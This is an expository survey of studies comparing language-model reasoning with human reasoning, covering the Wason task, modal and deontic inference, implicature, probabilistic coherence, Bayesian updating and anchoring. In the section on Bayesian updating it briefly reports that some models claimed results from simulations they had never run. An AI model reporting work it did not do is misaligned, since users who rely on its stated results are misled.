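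The order of premises also affects models. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a 2024 study, found that models did best when the premises came in the order in which a proof would use them, and that other orders could cut performance by more than 30 percent. It notes that people have the same preference but are much less affected. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning with generalisations that have exceptions, such as tentatively concluding that an animal isn't a bird because birds fly and it doesn't. On inferences of this form, without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o models did better when the specific fact came first and GPT-4 Turbo models did worse. Sensitivity to order is therefore weak evidence of a human-like process unless a theory of human reasoning predicts its direction.

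### Wason's selection task

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published what became the standard puzzle about reasoning with "if". Four cards show E, C, 4 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an E on one side, it has a 4 on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true? The answer is E and 5, because the 5 might have an E behind it. The 4 is irrelevant, since the rule allows any letter behind it. Fewer than 10 percent of people choose the right pair, and a common choice is E and 4.

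People do better when the rule states an obligation or a condition for permission. Given "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", they are more likely to check the spilled blood and the nurse without gloves, which is logically the same answer. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby attribute this to an evolved, specialised ability to catch people who break social rules. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed instead that people learn general schemas for permissions and obligations from everyday life. The task also changes slightly, because a nurse who breaks the rule doesn't make it false. People are now looking for who is breaking the rule, and the nurse without gloves is an obvious person to check.

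Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the same advantage in nine open-weight models. Half of their 160 problems used deontic rules (rules about what someone must or must not do), and half used arbitrary rules about symbols and words. They left out plain permissions, such as "If the lamp is on, the visitor is allowed to enter", because no card could reveal a violation. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right two cards. The table gives the percentage correct with a simple prompt and no worked examples. The first four models are reasoning models, which could think for at least 6,000 tokens, while the others had to answer immediately.

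| Model | Deontic rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 28.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Every model did better on deontic rules than on arbitrary ones, as people do. All of them scored above the human rate of 10 percent on arbitrary rules. That comparison is inexact because Wason's task is very likely in the models' training data, and because three quarters of the rules contained a "not", which changes the difficulty.

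Abe and colleagues added the negations to separate two explanations of the usual mistake, which is picking E and 4. People who make it may be looking for cases that fit the rule (confirmation bias), or may just be picking the cards that the rule mentions (matching bias). If the rule is changed to "If a card has an E on one side, it does not have a 4 on the other", a person looking for cases that fit should switch to E and 5. People tend to stay with E and 4, which is now correct, so matching explains their choices better.

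Several models show the same pattern on deontic rules. Llama 3.3 70B always picked the card that showed the rule's second part was broken when the rule mentioned what was on the card, but only 47.5 percent of the time when the rule didn't mention it. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 92.5 and 47.5 percent. The other three reasoning models made almost no mistakes on these rules.

On arbitrary rules, the reasoning models' mistakes are stranger. They usually found the two right cards but often turned over an extra one, typically not one that the rule mentioned. The wording may explain this. Wason's puzzle normally specifies what kind of thing is on each side of a card, but the sample prompt that Abe and colleagues print does not. In that prompt, the rule says that if a symbol is a spiral, the opposite side is a primary colour, and one of the cards shows a triangle. The prompt doesn't rule out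 a spiral behind the triangle, which would break the rule, so a very literal reader has to check. With affirmative rules like this one, gpt-oss-120b turned over the card corresponding to the triangle 40 percent of the time and Qwen3-32B 25 percent. When the rule required the opposite side *not* to be of some kind, a hidden spiral would not break it, and neither model ever turned that card over.

If that happened, some of these answers were correct on a literal reading. It would also explain part of the advantage on deontic rules, which are about people's actions and don't mention the sides of cards.

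### A fixed "yes" or "no"

Other errors have no obvious human counterpart. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2024) gave Wason-type problems to earlier models and concluded that human performance only partly predicted the models' biases. The clearest recent example is in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), which tests simple inferences with words like "probably", "might" and "must". It reported results in July 2026 for 29 models on 14,320 prompts, which cover ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. One valid pattern goes from "Savir is probably going to be at the party" to "Savir might be at the party". An invalid one goes from "Savir will probably come" and "Ashwin will probably come" to "Probably both will come". If each has a 60 percent chance of coming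 and they decide independently, the chance that both come is 36 percent.

Each question also has a negated version, such as "Is it false that…?", which reverses the correct answer. Hasan and colleagues could therefore measure accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no". They call the lower of the two the competence floor:

floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct).

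The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right 54.8 percent of the time but showed almost no reasoning. On affirmative questions, it accepted 99.7 percent of the valid inferences and rejected only 3 percent of the invalid ones. Its floor was 0.095, compared with 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 0.5 for one that answers at random.

Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B had the highest, at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642. Claude Opus 4.7 had a floor of 0.570, and GPT-5.4-mini had one of 0.455. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". People answering surveys tend to lean towards agreement, and if models had learned this habit from human text, most of them would presumably lean the same way. The split suggests that the bias comes from something particular to each model, though Hasan and colleagues did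 not test people on the same questions.

The floor understates how well the strongest models perform. One of the negated forms is "Does it not follow that…?", which English speakers often use to invite agreement, so that "yes" means that it does follow. The answer key is based on the literal meaning, and average accuracy on this form was 29.2 percent. In a separate comparison, changing "Is it incorrect…?" or "Is it invalid…?" to a form with "not correct" or "not valid" cut Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 78.5 to 17.5 percent. Many people would probably give the same "wrong" answers. On affirmative questions alone, the lower of the two accuracies was 0.98 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.87 for Opus 4.7. Only 10 of the 29 models scored above 0.5 even on these questions, so the finding that models give a fixed answer still holds for the weaker ones.

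The answer key is debatable in another case. Sonnet 4.6 rejected the inference to "probably both" about 96 percent of the time when it concerned two people at one party, but only 56 percent of the time when one person would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Hasan and colleagues treat the two versions as logically identical. But if the presentation is at that event, giving it entails attending, so "probably both" does follow.

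All these figures are for answers given without much reasoning. Hasan and colleagues read only the first word of each answer, switched off thinking in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and set the gpt-oss models to their lowest reasoning level. Two of the three DeepSeek-R1 models, which are designed to reason, had the lowest floors in the test with thinking off. The smallest of the three answered neither "yes" nor "no" to 61.5 percent of the prompts. Qwen3-14B had a floor of 0.377 here with thinking off and solved 97.5 percent of the deontic card problems with thinking on, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Nobody has yet published results on these probability questions for a leading model that could reason at length first.

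## Everyday inferences where models are more formal than people

Some of the answer keys in earlier tests were mistaken, but other disagreements are harder to settle. For a few common inferences, ordinary speakers tend to give the opposite answer from textbook logic, and logicians dispute which is correct. Reasoning models mostly give the textbook answer.

### Four disputed inferences

Textbook logic treats "if A, then B" as a material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. This means that "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" follows from "2 + 2 does not equal 5". Most people would reject this inference because they expect the two halves of a conditional to be related.

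In 1941, Alf Ross pointed out a similar oddity about obligation. In standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation and permission, you must do something if you do it in every situation where all duties are met. If you tell the truth in all of those situations, you also tell the truth or lie in all of them. So "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie". The conclusion sounds wrong because it seems to offer lying as a way of doing your duty.

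Ordinary speakers draw inferences about permission that standard deontic logic rejects. Someone who hears "You may have cake or fruit" will conclude that they may have cake, an inference linguists call free choice. It is invalid in standard deontic logic, where a permission requires only one permissible situation, and that could be one with fruit and no cake. Adding free choice to the logic creates a new problem. "You may have cake" already implies "You may have cake or the silverware" in this logic, so anyone allowed cake could also take the silverware. There is no consensus on which principle to give up to avoid this result.

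"You may take the train" also tends to suggest that you are allowed not to take it. The usual explanation, from the philosopher Paul Grice, is that hearers expect speakers to say as much as is relevant, and a speaker who thought the train was compulsory would have said "must". A conclusion that hearers draw this way is called an implicature. Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, as in "You may take the train, and in fact you have to", which suggests that the implicature is not part of the sentence's literal meaning.

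### Two answer keys for the same arguments

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tests these inferences with 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns. Each argument has a formal label, for whether it is valid in classical logic and its standard extensions, and an everyday label, for whether people would ordinarily accept it. The labels agree for four patterns, including modus ponens and the plainly bad inference from "It is raining" to "It is raining and it is cold". They differ for the other six, which are the vacuous conditional, Ross's inference, and two versions each of free choice and "may" to "may not", one about permission and one about possibility. Models had to say whether the conclusion followed, answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

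Ozeki and colleagues define formalist bias over the 120 arguments whose labels differ:

formalist bias = share of answers matching the formal label − share matching the everyday label.

It runs from −1 to 1, and "undetermined" matches neither label. The study tested four open-weight reasoning models and three models without reasoning training. These included one pair from OLMo 3.1 and one from Qwen3; the models in each pair shared a base model but differed in their later training.

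The reasoning models got every argument right where the two labels agree. For the arguments where the labels differ, the table shows the percentage on which models matched the everyday label.

| Inference | Everyday label | Reasoning models | Other models, chain of thought | Other models, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conditional | reject | 1.3 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Ross's inference | reject | 12.5 | 50.0 | 3.3 |
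| Free choice, permission | accept | 36.3 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| Free choice, possibility | accept | 58.8 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| "May" to "may not" | accept | 16.3 | 38.3 | 53.3 |
| "Might" to "might not" | accept | 2.5 | 41.7 | 61.7 |

All four reasoning models had a positive formalist bias, from 0.36 for OLMo to 0.75 for gpt-oss-120b. The models without reasoning training ranged from −0.41 to −0.12 when they wrote a chain of thought. The matched pairs differed in the same direction, with OLMo scoring 0.36 with reasoning training and −0.12 without it, and Qwen3 scoring 0.45 and −0.27. The preference for explicit rules also appears in some of the models' causal judgements.

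The negative scores of the models without reasoning training may partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes" rather than agreement with everyday inference. Of the 120 arguments, 80 have "yes" as the everyday answer and 40 have "no", so a program that always said "yes" would score (40 − 80)/120, or −0.33, which is close to these models' scores. When they answered immediately, they rejected only about 60 percent of the arguments that both standards reject, though some of their other answers were "undetermined". A tendency to say "yes" does not explain the reasoning models' positive scores, since those models accepted and rejected arguments correctly wherever the two standards agree.

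Reasoning training doesn't fully explain when models treat Ross's inference formally. Models without that training accepted the inference almost every time when they answered immediately, but rejected it half the time after writing out their reasoning. In one example, Qwen3 answered that "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" does not imply that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home, partly on the grounds that burning plastic is bad for health and the environment. Those harms have little to do with whether the conclusion follows, so some of the agreement with the everyday label could again be due to the content effect.

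### Telling the model which standard to use

Ozeki and colleagues also told the models which standard to apply. When told to use strict formal logic, six of the seven models matched the formal label at least 91 percent of the time. Telling them to consider what people would naturally infer had less effect. It raised gpt-oss-120b's agreement with the everyday label from 9 to 49 percent, and the Qwen3 reasoning model's from 28 to 76 percent. The effect of telling models to decide first which standard suited the case varied widely. The smaller gpt-oss model barely changed, while the OLMo reasoning model's formalist bias fell from 0.36 to −0.48.

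The paper's conclusion that instructions give only limited control fits the gpt-oss models, but the other two reasoning models showed a large shift. Nobody knows what score would count as complete success, because no one has measured how often people agree with the everyday labels.

Worked examples seem to convey a standard more effectively. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark from the same group, with 640 problems about obligation and permission. Its answer key followed ordinary intuition on Ross's inference and free choice. Without examples, GPT-4o rejected Ross's inference 40 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 10 percent of the time. With one example of each pattern in the prompt, both rejected it every time. The example for Ross's inference was his own, about posting a letter or burning it, so the models may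 have only copied its answer for arguments of the same form.

The benchmark's free-choice results are less clear, because the paper's text conflicts with its full table of results. According to the text, models did well on inferences such as "apple or banana, so apple", but in the table GPT-4o scores 57 percent and Llama 3.3 70B scores zero. Both models also have perfect scores in the table on commonsense examples of the reverse inference, from "cake" to "cake or cookies", yet the paper prints one such example that both got wrong. The table's columns for the two inferences are probably swapped. If so, GPT-4o accepted free choice 90 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B always did.

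Ozeki and colleagues also report that GPT-4o was inconsistent on the 2025 benchmark. It accepted the inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" every time, but the logically equivalent one from "obligatory" to "permitted" only 57 percent of the time. The wording explains some of this. In one problem, GPT-4o had to judge whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". It answered no, on the grounds that being able to choose suggests the matter is optional. This is an error by the 2025 key, but the 2026 study counts the step from "may" to "may not" as acceptable everyday reasoning, and by that standard GPT-4o's answer was defensible. The two keys can't both be right about a single sense of "may", because if "must" implied "may" and "may" implied "may not", every obligation would be optional.

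### The same model with more time to think

A reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart differ in training as well as in how long they think. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, varied only the amount of thinking, which removed the difference in training. They asked, for example, whether a person who says "Some boys play" believes that not all of them do. "Not all" is an implicature of "some", much as "may not" is of "may". Other questions tested whether "or" suggests "not both".

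Turning thinking on reduced the share of Qwen3-32B's answers that included the implicature by 51 percentage points for "some" and 47 for "or". In GPT-5, the share was 21 and 19 points lower at high effort than at minimal effort. Of 40 open reasoning models, 30 became more literal about at least one of the two words and 4 became less literal. DeepSeek-V4 drew the "not all" inference more often with thinking on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also drew it more often when the options were "yes" and "no", but less often when it had three options.

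Kou and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at various points and asked for an answer to see when the change happened. Qwen3-8B gave the "not all" reading 36 percent of the time with no reasoning, 52 percent after 128 tokens and 1 percent at the end. So the model could produce the ordinary reading but moved away from it as it kept reasoning. Reasoning didn't make models worse at understanding speakers in general. It made Qwen3-8B 17.5 points more accurate on one test of indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?"

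Training also matters, but the stage responsible differs between model families. OLMo 3's base model, tested without thinking, gave the "not all" reading 76 percent of the time. That fell to 40 percent after training on examples of long reasoning, but was 78 percent when reinforcement learning on mathematics was applied directly to the base model. In Tülu 3, the drop came when developers trained the model to prefer some answers over others.

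### Conditionals in four languages

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one problem, Mary said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. Asked whether Paul got the money, based on what Mary says, the expected answer is no, because people usually take such an offer to mean "only if". In another problem, John isn't hungry, and Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The expected answer to whether there is pizza is yes, since the pizza doesn't depend on John's appetite. Linguists call this a biscuit conditional, after an example of J. L. Austin's.

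People gave the expected answer more than 88 percent of the time for offers like Mary's and 57 percent of the time for biscuit conditionals. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly followed the truth table, under which nothing follows about the rest of a conditional when its "if" clause is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11 percent of the offers and 3 percent of the biscuit conditionals. The expected answer is "no" for the offers and "yes" for the biscuit conditionals, so the model presumably answered that Mary's words don't settle the matter.

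Eight other models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4 Fast, made a different mistake and read nearly every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 70B gave the expected answer to 97 percent of the offers, more often than people did, but to only 17 percent of the biscuit conditionals. These models are less formal than textbook logic, but they don't reason much more like people, because they apply one rule to two kinds of sentence that people distinguish.

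Morosi and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning models and others, which seems to conflict with the 2026 study by Ozeki and colleagues. But the comparison is weak because it includes control questions that most models answered correctly and classes GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning training, as a reasoning model.

### Misreading the speaker or answering the question

One interpretation of these results is that the models misread what speakers mean. Morosi and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards literal meaning over context. In practice, a user who writes that some of the tests failed probably means that not all of them did, and an assistant that leaves open the possibility that they all failed has missed this.

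The other interpretation is that the models answered a logical question correctly, while the everyday labels record what people conclude from a speaker's choice of words. How well this defence works depends on the question. In 2026, Ozeki and colleagues asked whether statement B "follows from" statement A, which someone who has studied logic would read as a question about validity. "You may take the train" does not entail that you may stay at home. The defence is much weaker against the results of Kou and colleagues, because they asked what the speaker believed, and a model that checks what "some" strictly entails is answering a different question.

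The defence also assumes that classical logic gives the right answer to the logical question. For conditionals, most specialists think it does not. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally reject the material conditional as an account of the English "if", and call its use as a benchmark of correct reasoning a "serious blindspot". One of their arguments concerns a fair coin. The probability that it will land heads if someone flips it is 0.5, however likely the flip is. The material conditional is false only if someone flips the coin and it lands tails, so its probability is

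1 − 0.5 × (probability of a flip).

If the coin has a 10 percent chance of being flipped, that comes to 0.95, an absurd estimate of the chance of heads if it is flipped.

On the most popular alternative, "if A, then B" is true when B holds in all the relevant possible worlds where A does. The Qwen3 reasoning model accepted a vacuous argument about the Eiffel Tower that is invalid on this view, because the tower's not being in London doesn't determine what is true in the worlds where it is. But "If 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" is still true, because 2 + 2 equals 5 in no possible world, so there are no counterexamples. Relevance logics reject both because they require a connection between premises and conclusion.

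*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (Gheorghiu, 2026) argues that the material conditional captures statements of general patterns, such as "If the barometer needle falls, there will be a storm". That sentence remains true on a day when the needle is steady, because a theory of the weather makes it true. Conditionals about unicorns and arithmetic sound absurd, on this account, because no sensible theory covers both topics, and without a theory they are neither true nor false. This gives the models' judgments only limited support, since they accepted vacuous conditionals because a single clause was false, whereas Gheorghiu relies on a background theory that links the two clauses.

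The "formal" label in the 2026 study by Ozeki and colleagues presupposes that classical logic and its standard extensions set the norm. That assumption is much more widely accepted for some of the cases grouped under "formalist bias" than for others. Most theorists of conditionals would say that a reasoning model makes a logical mistake when it accepts a vacuous conditional, but most would say that it is right to deny that "may" entails "may not".

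Giving each argument a single everyday label assumes that people ordinarily agree on it and that experts know their verdict. Gemini 3 Flash drafted most of the arguments, and annotators trained in logic chose those that best represented each pattern. Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how well the labels match people's judgements. People split 57 to 43 over whether there was pizza in the oven. If they split as evenly over whether "You may take the train" implies that you may also not take it, neither answer could count as the human one.

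## Reasoning under uncertainty

The conclusions of many everyday inferences are only more or less probable. A reasoner can still get these inferences wrong. Their credences may be incoherent, meaning they break the laws of probability. The reasoner may also respond too strongly or too weakly to new evidence, or change their answer because of a detail that carries no information, such as the order or wording of the options.

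### Probabilities that cannot all be right

Suppose someone puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6, of cold at 0.5, of both at 0.3 and of at least one at 0.9. Each number is reasonable by itself, but the laws of probability require that

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Adding 0.6 and 0.5 counts cold, rainy days twice, so their probability, 0.3, has to be subtracted once, which makes the chance of rain or cold 0.8. At least one of the four numbers has to change, though the rule doesn't determine which.

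In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models against eight identities of this kind. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and told the models to reply with only a number. No model was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer, and all four showed the same pattern of errors as people.

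One explanation of the human pattern, the Bayesian Sampler, is that people imagine a few cases, count those in which the event happens, and then pull the result towards the middle. If *θ* is the person's underlying probability, *N* the number of imagined cases and *β* the strength of the pull, the average answer is

(*Nθ* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*).

With *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, this is 0.8*θ* + 0.1. The probabilities of an event and its opposite still add to 1, but those of four mutually exclusive possibilities add to 1.2. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes the same pattern in people, whose answers add to about 1 for two possibilities and to more than 1 for three or more. In the identity about rain and cold, the pull cancels because two terms are positive and two are negative. People satisfy that identity on average.

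The resemblance is weak evidence that models and people reason alike. Zhu and Griffiths note that a person who answered 0.5 to every question would also produce this pattern. Their results did not distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from a rival theory based on random noise.

Newer models seldom make the best-known human mistake of this kind, the conjunction fallacy, which means rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never made it in English, and Mistral Large made it 10 percent of the time. A second test checked whether probabilities moved in the expected direction as a quantity in the question grew. They moved the other way in 28 to 33 percent of cases, which is not strictly incoherent because the laws of probability don't determine which direction to expect.

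In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence as the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's stated probabilities. They gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next one. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other, but the third number should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A bettor who bought bets on the fall and the rise and sold one on the combination would gain 1.1 cents per dollar staked whatever the stock did. Equivalently, the model would have to change each of the three numbers by 1.1 percentage points to become coherent.

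The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent of the 15 models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), although coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

These figures come from asking each question in a new session. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions about a stock at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar difference in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using questions about future events. Across separate chats, the models they tested broke basic rules in more than half of the scenarios in almost every comparison. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10 percent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

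It is debatable whether incoherence across chats breaks the norm, which concerns one reasoner's credences at one time. The model starts each chat with the same parameters and the same information, so nothing justifies the different answers, but it has no record of what it answered in other chats. A single chat is an easier test, because the model can calculate later answers from earlier ones with simple arithmetic. Either way, the incoherence is a practical problem for a user who combines answers from several chats.

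Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, also used separate sessions but asked about facts that the models had to infer from records. In one problem, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Their track records imply a 0.258 chance that one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is a careful source. The chance that the plant will close is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance has to be the weighted average of the two:

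0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the model's direct answer with the average implied by its other answers. The two differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For all seven models, the gaps were close to zero on synthetic problems that stated every number. They were mostly larger when the problem used words like "usually", and largest when the claim combined several smaller claims.

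Potash asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish lasting inconsistency from answers that merely changed with the wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini's tended to persist. Direct answers tended to be too high relative to the implied average in Claude Haiku 5.5 and too low in Gemini 3.8 Flash, which counts against a shared human-like bias.

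The gap between a model's two figures is also useful as a warning of error, because computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. When the figures were far apart, the model's direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth as when they nearly agreed.

### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule gives the credence that a reasoner should have after conditionalizing on evidence:

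P(hypothesis, given evidence) = P(hypothesis) × P(evidence, given hypothesis) / P(evidence).

Filbry and colleagues tested models with invented proteins, so that the models could not rely on memory. The prompt described eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. It gave the initial probability of each class and the probability of each experimental result for each class. The model chose an experiment, received the result, revised its probabilities and repeated this up to six times.

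Without reasoning, every model ended up giving the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most probable class but gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. Their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

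A harder version had no exact formula, and the right method was to simulate many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly when it could not run a simulation. Models in this position identified the need for one, and some reported results from simulations they had not run. When Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the program.

Evidence is often someone else's answer rather than an experimental result. Suppose a model considers answer A nine times as probable as answer B, and a source then proposes a third answer, C. The source's answer should make C more probable, but A should stay nine times as probable as B unless the source's mistakes depend on which answer is true. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much of such a preference nine models kept on arithmetic problems. The models' earlier answers had a weight between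 0.20 and 0.65, where 1 is the Bayesian weight. At a weight of 0.5, the ratio of 9 to 1 shrinks to its square root, 3 to 1. The models kept more of their earlier preferences when the new answer came from a user than when it came from a software tool.

In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models were better at estimating hidden quantities over a conversation, but their better estimates did not reliably improve their forecasts.

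### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it

A reasoner who updates perfectly on evidence can still fail by gathering the wrong evidence. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to measure how well a player chooses evidence separately from how well they update on it. The game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90 percent of the time and the other three 50 percent. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable, and the player presses one of the rest. The game ends without warning after 2 to 15 rounds, and the player then has to name the button that favours red.

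Every button starts with a probability of 0.25. If button A shows red, Bayes' rule raises its probability to

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375.

If A then shows green, the probability that it is the favoured button falls to about 0.11, because the favoured button shows green only 10 percent of the time. The best final answer is always the button with the highest probability. The best way to choose which buttons to press is much harder to calculate, so Guiomar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose them, and treated its choices as close to optimal.

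They then split each player's shortfall into two parts. The inference loss is how much more often the player would have won by applying Bayes' rule to the evidence they had collected. The sampling loss is how much more often the trained program, which also applied Bayes' rule at the end, won by collecting better evidence.

Forty-six people completed 100 games each and won about 61 percent of them, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well, while the top quarter of people won about 7 percentage points more. Extended reasoning greatly reduced the models' inference loss but reduced their sampling loss only a little. The best reasoning models matched or beat people on inference loss, but the top quarter of people remained well ahead on sampling loss. Models with little or no reasoning hardly benefited from longer games, which suggests that they failed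 to use the extra evidence.

Guiomar and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of how players used evidence, with separate parameters for memory, decisiveness, bias towards particular buttons and attention to which buttons were available. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B with low reasoning effort gave too much weight to early results and stayed with its first favourite after later evidence supported a different button. With high effort, it switched at about the same point as a Bayesian would.

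The sampling results are less certain than the inference results. People used a graphical interface that blocked unavailable buttons, while models sometimes chose them, which may explain part of the models' disadvantage. The paper's first title also claims more than the inference results support, since a model and a skilled person will look alike if both approach the Bayesian answer. The ICML conference version has a more neutral title, *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, and its abstract no longer describes the models' changing beliefs as "strikingly human-like".

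### Everyday guesses and the spread of human answers

Outside experiments, people rarely know the relevant probabilities. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected judgements on 210 ordinary inferences. For example, if there was a drought, how likely is it that the crops perished, or that the water became contaminated? Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each one 30 times.

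People used the whole scale. Their ratings of a single inference usually clustered around one value, and the spread was widest when that value was near the middle. People never agreed that an inference was moderately likely. The average ratings were stable. When 30 new participants rated 30 of the inferences, their averages had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones.

The models largely agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but they seldom gave ratings near the middle. A model's 30 answers to a question also varied much less than the answers of 30 people, and Gemini 3's varied less than people's on every one of the 210 inferences. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not make the answers vary as much as people's, and some models began to write endless random text before reaching that point. Asking models to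 play different characters had little effect. More reasoning effort did not significantly change any model's median rating on any of the 30 inferences that Kamath and colleagues checked.

They describe the narrow spread as a failure to match people, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model to simulate a survey, but it isn't clearly a failure of reasoning. Zhu and Griffiths point out that credences should stay the same while the evidence does, so by that norm a model that gives the same number 30 times does better than one that varies. The comparison also sets repeated answers from one model against single answers from many people. A closer comparison would be with one person answering the same question several times. People do vary when they repeat a judgement, but that variation also departs from the norm.

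People can rationally disagree about how likely something is. Someone who grew up on a farm has different evidence about droughts from someone who didn't, and subjective Bayesians allow people to start from different credences even with the same evidence. No norm of inference requires a single reasoner to reproduce the whole range of people's credences.

The models' avoidance of middling ratings is more worrying. If an outcome follows about half the time, a rating of 90 is wrong however consistently a model gives it. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident, in line with earlier research. But there are no correct ratings to compare the models' ratings with, and the median human rating is only an estimate. To establish overconfidence, researchers would need to find out how often the outcomes occur, for example how often crops perish in a drought.

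### Details that should make no difference

Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the user to their questions about stocks. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, including "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" and a remark about having had coffee. One of the largest increases in incoherence came from a note in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. Some notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. A plausible reason is that a number like 70 percent pulls up the probabilities of both an event and its opposite, so that they add up to more than 1.

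Psychologists call the pull of an arbitrary number anchoring. It is one of six biases in Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, which tests the common idea that a model will be less biased if it thinks for longer. The idea comes from dual-process theory. Kraishan took 30 short scenarios about management decisions from an existing benchmark, five for each bias. Each scenario has a control version and one that adds the manipulation, such as an irrelevant number. The model answers both by choosing a point on a scale with 7 or 11 options, and its score is

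± (average answer with the manipulation − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1),

with the sign chosen so that a shift in the usual human direction is positive. A score of 0 means that the manipulation made no difference on average. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and recorded how many the models used, which was often very different from the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 used none at the lowest setting and averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the others. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not follow the limits and used more than 1,000 tokens on average even when the limit was zero. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the tokens used and left out those two models' results at the zero setting.

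The table shows scores averaged over all models and settings, with p-values corrected for testing six biases. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real effect.

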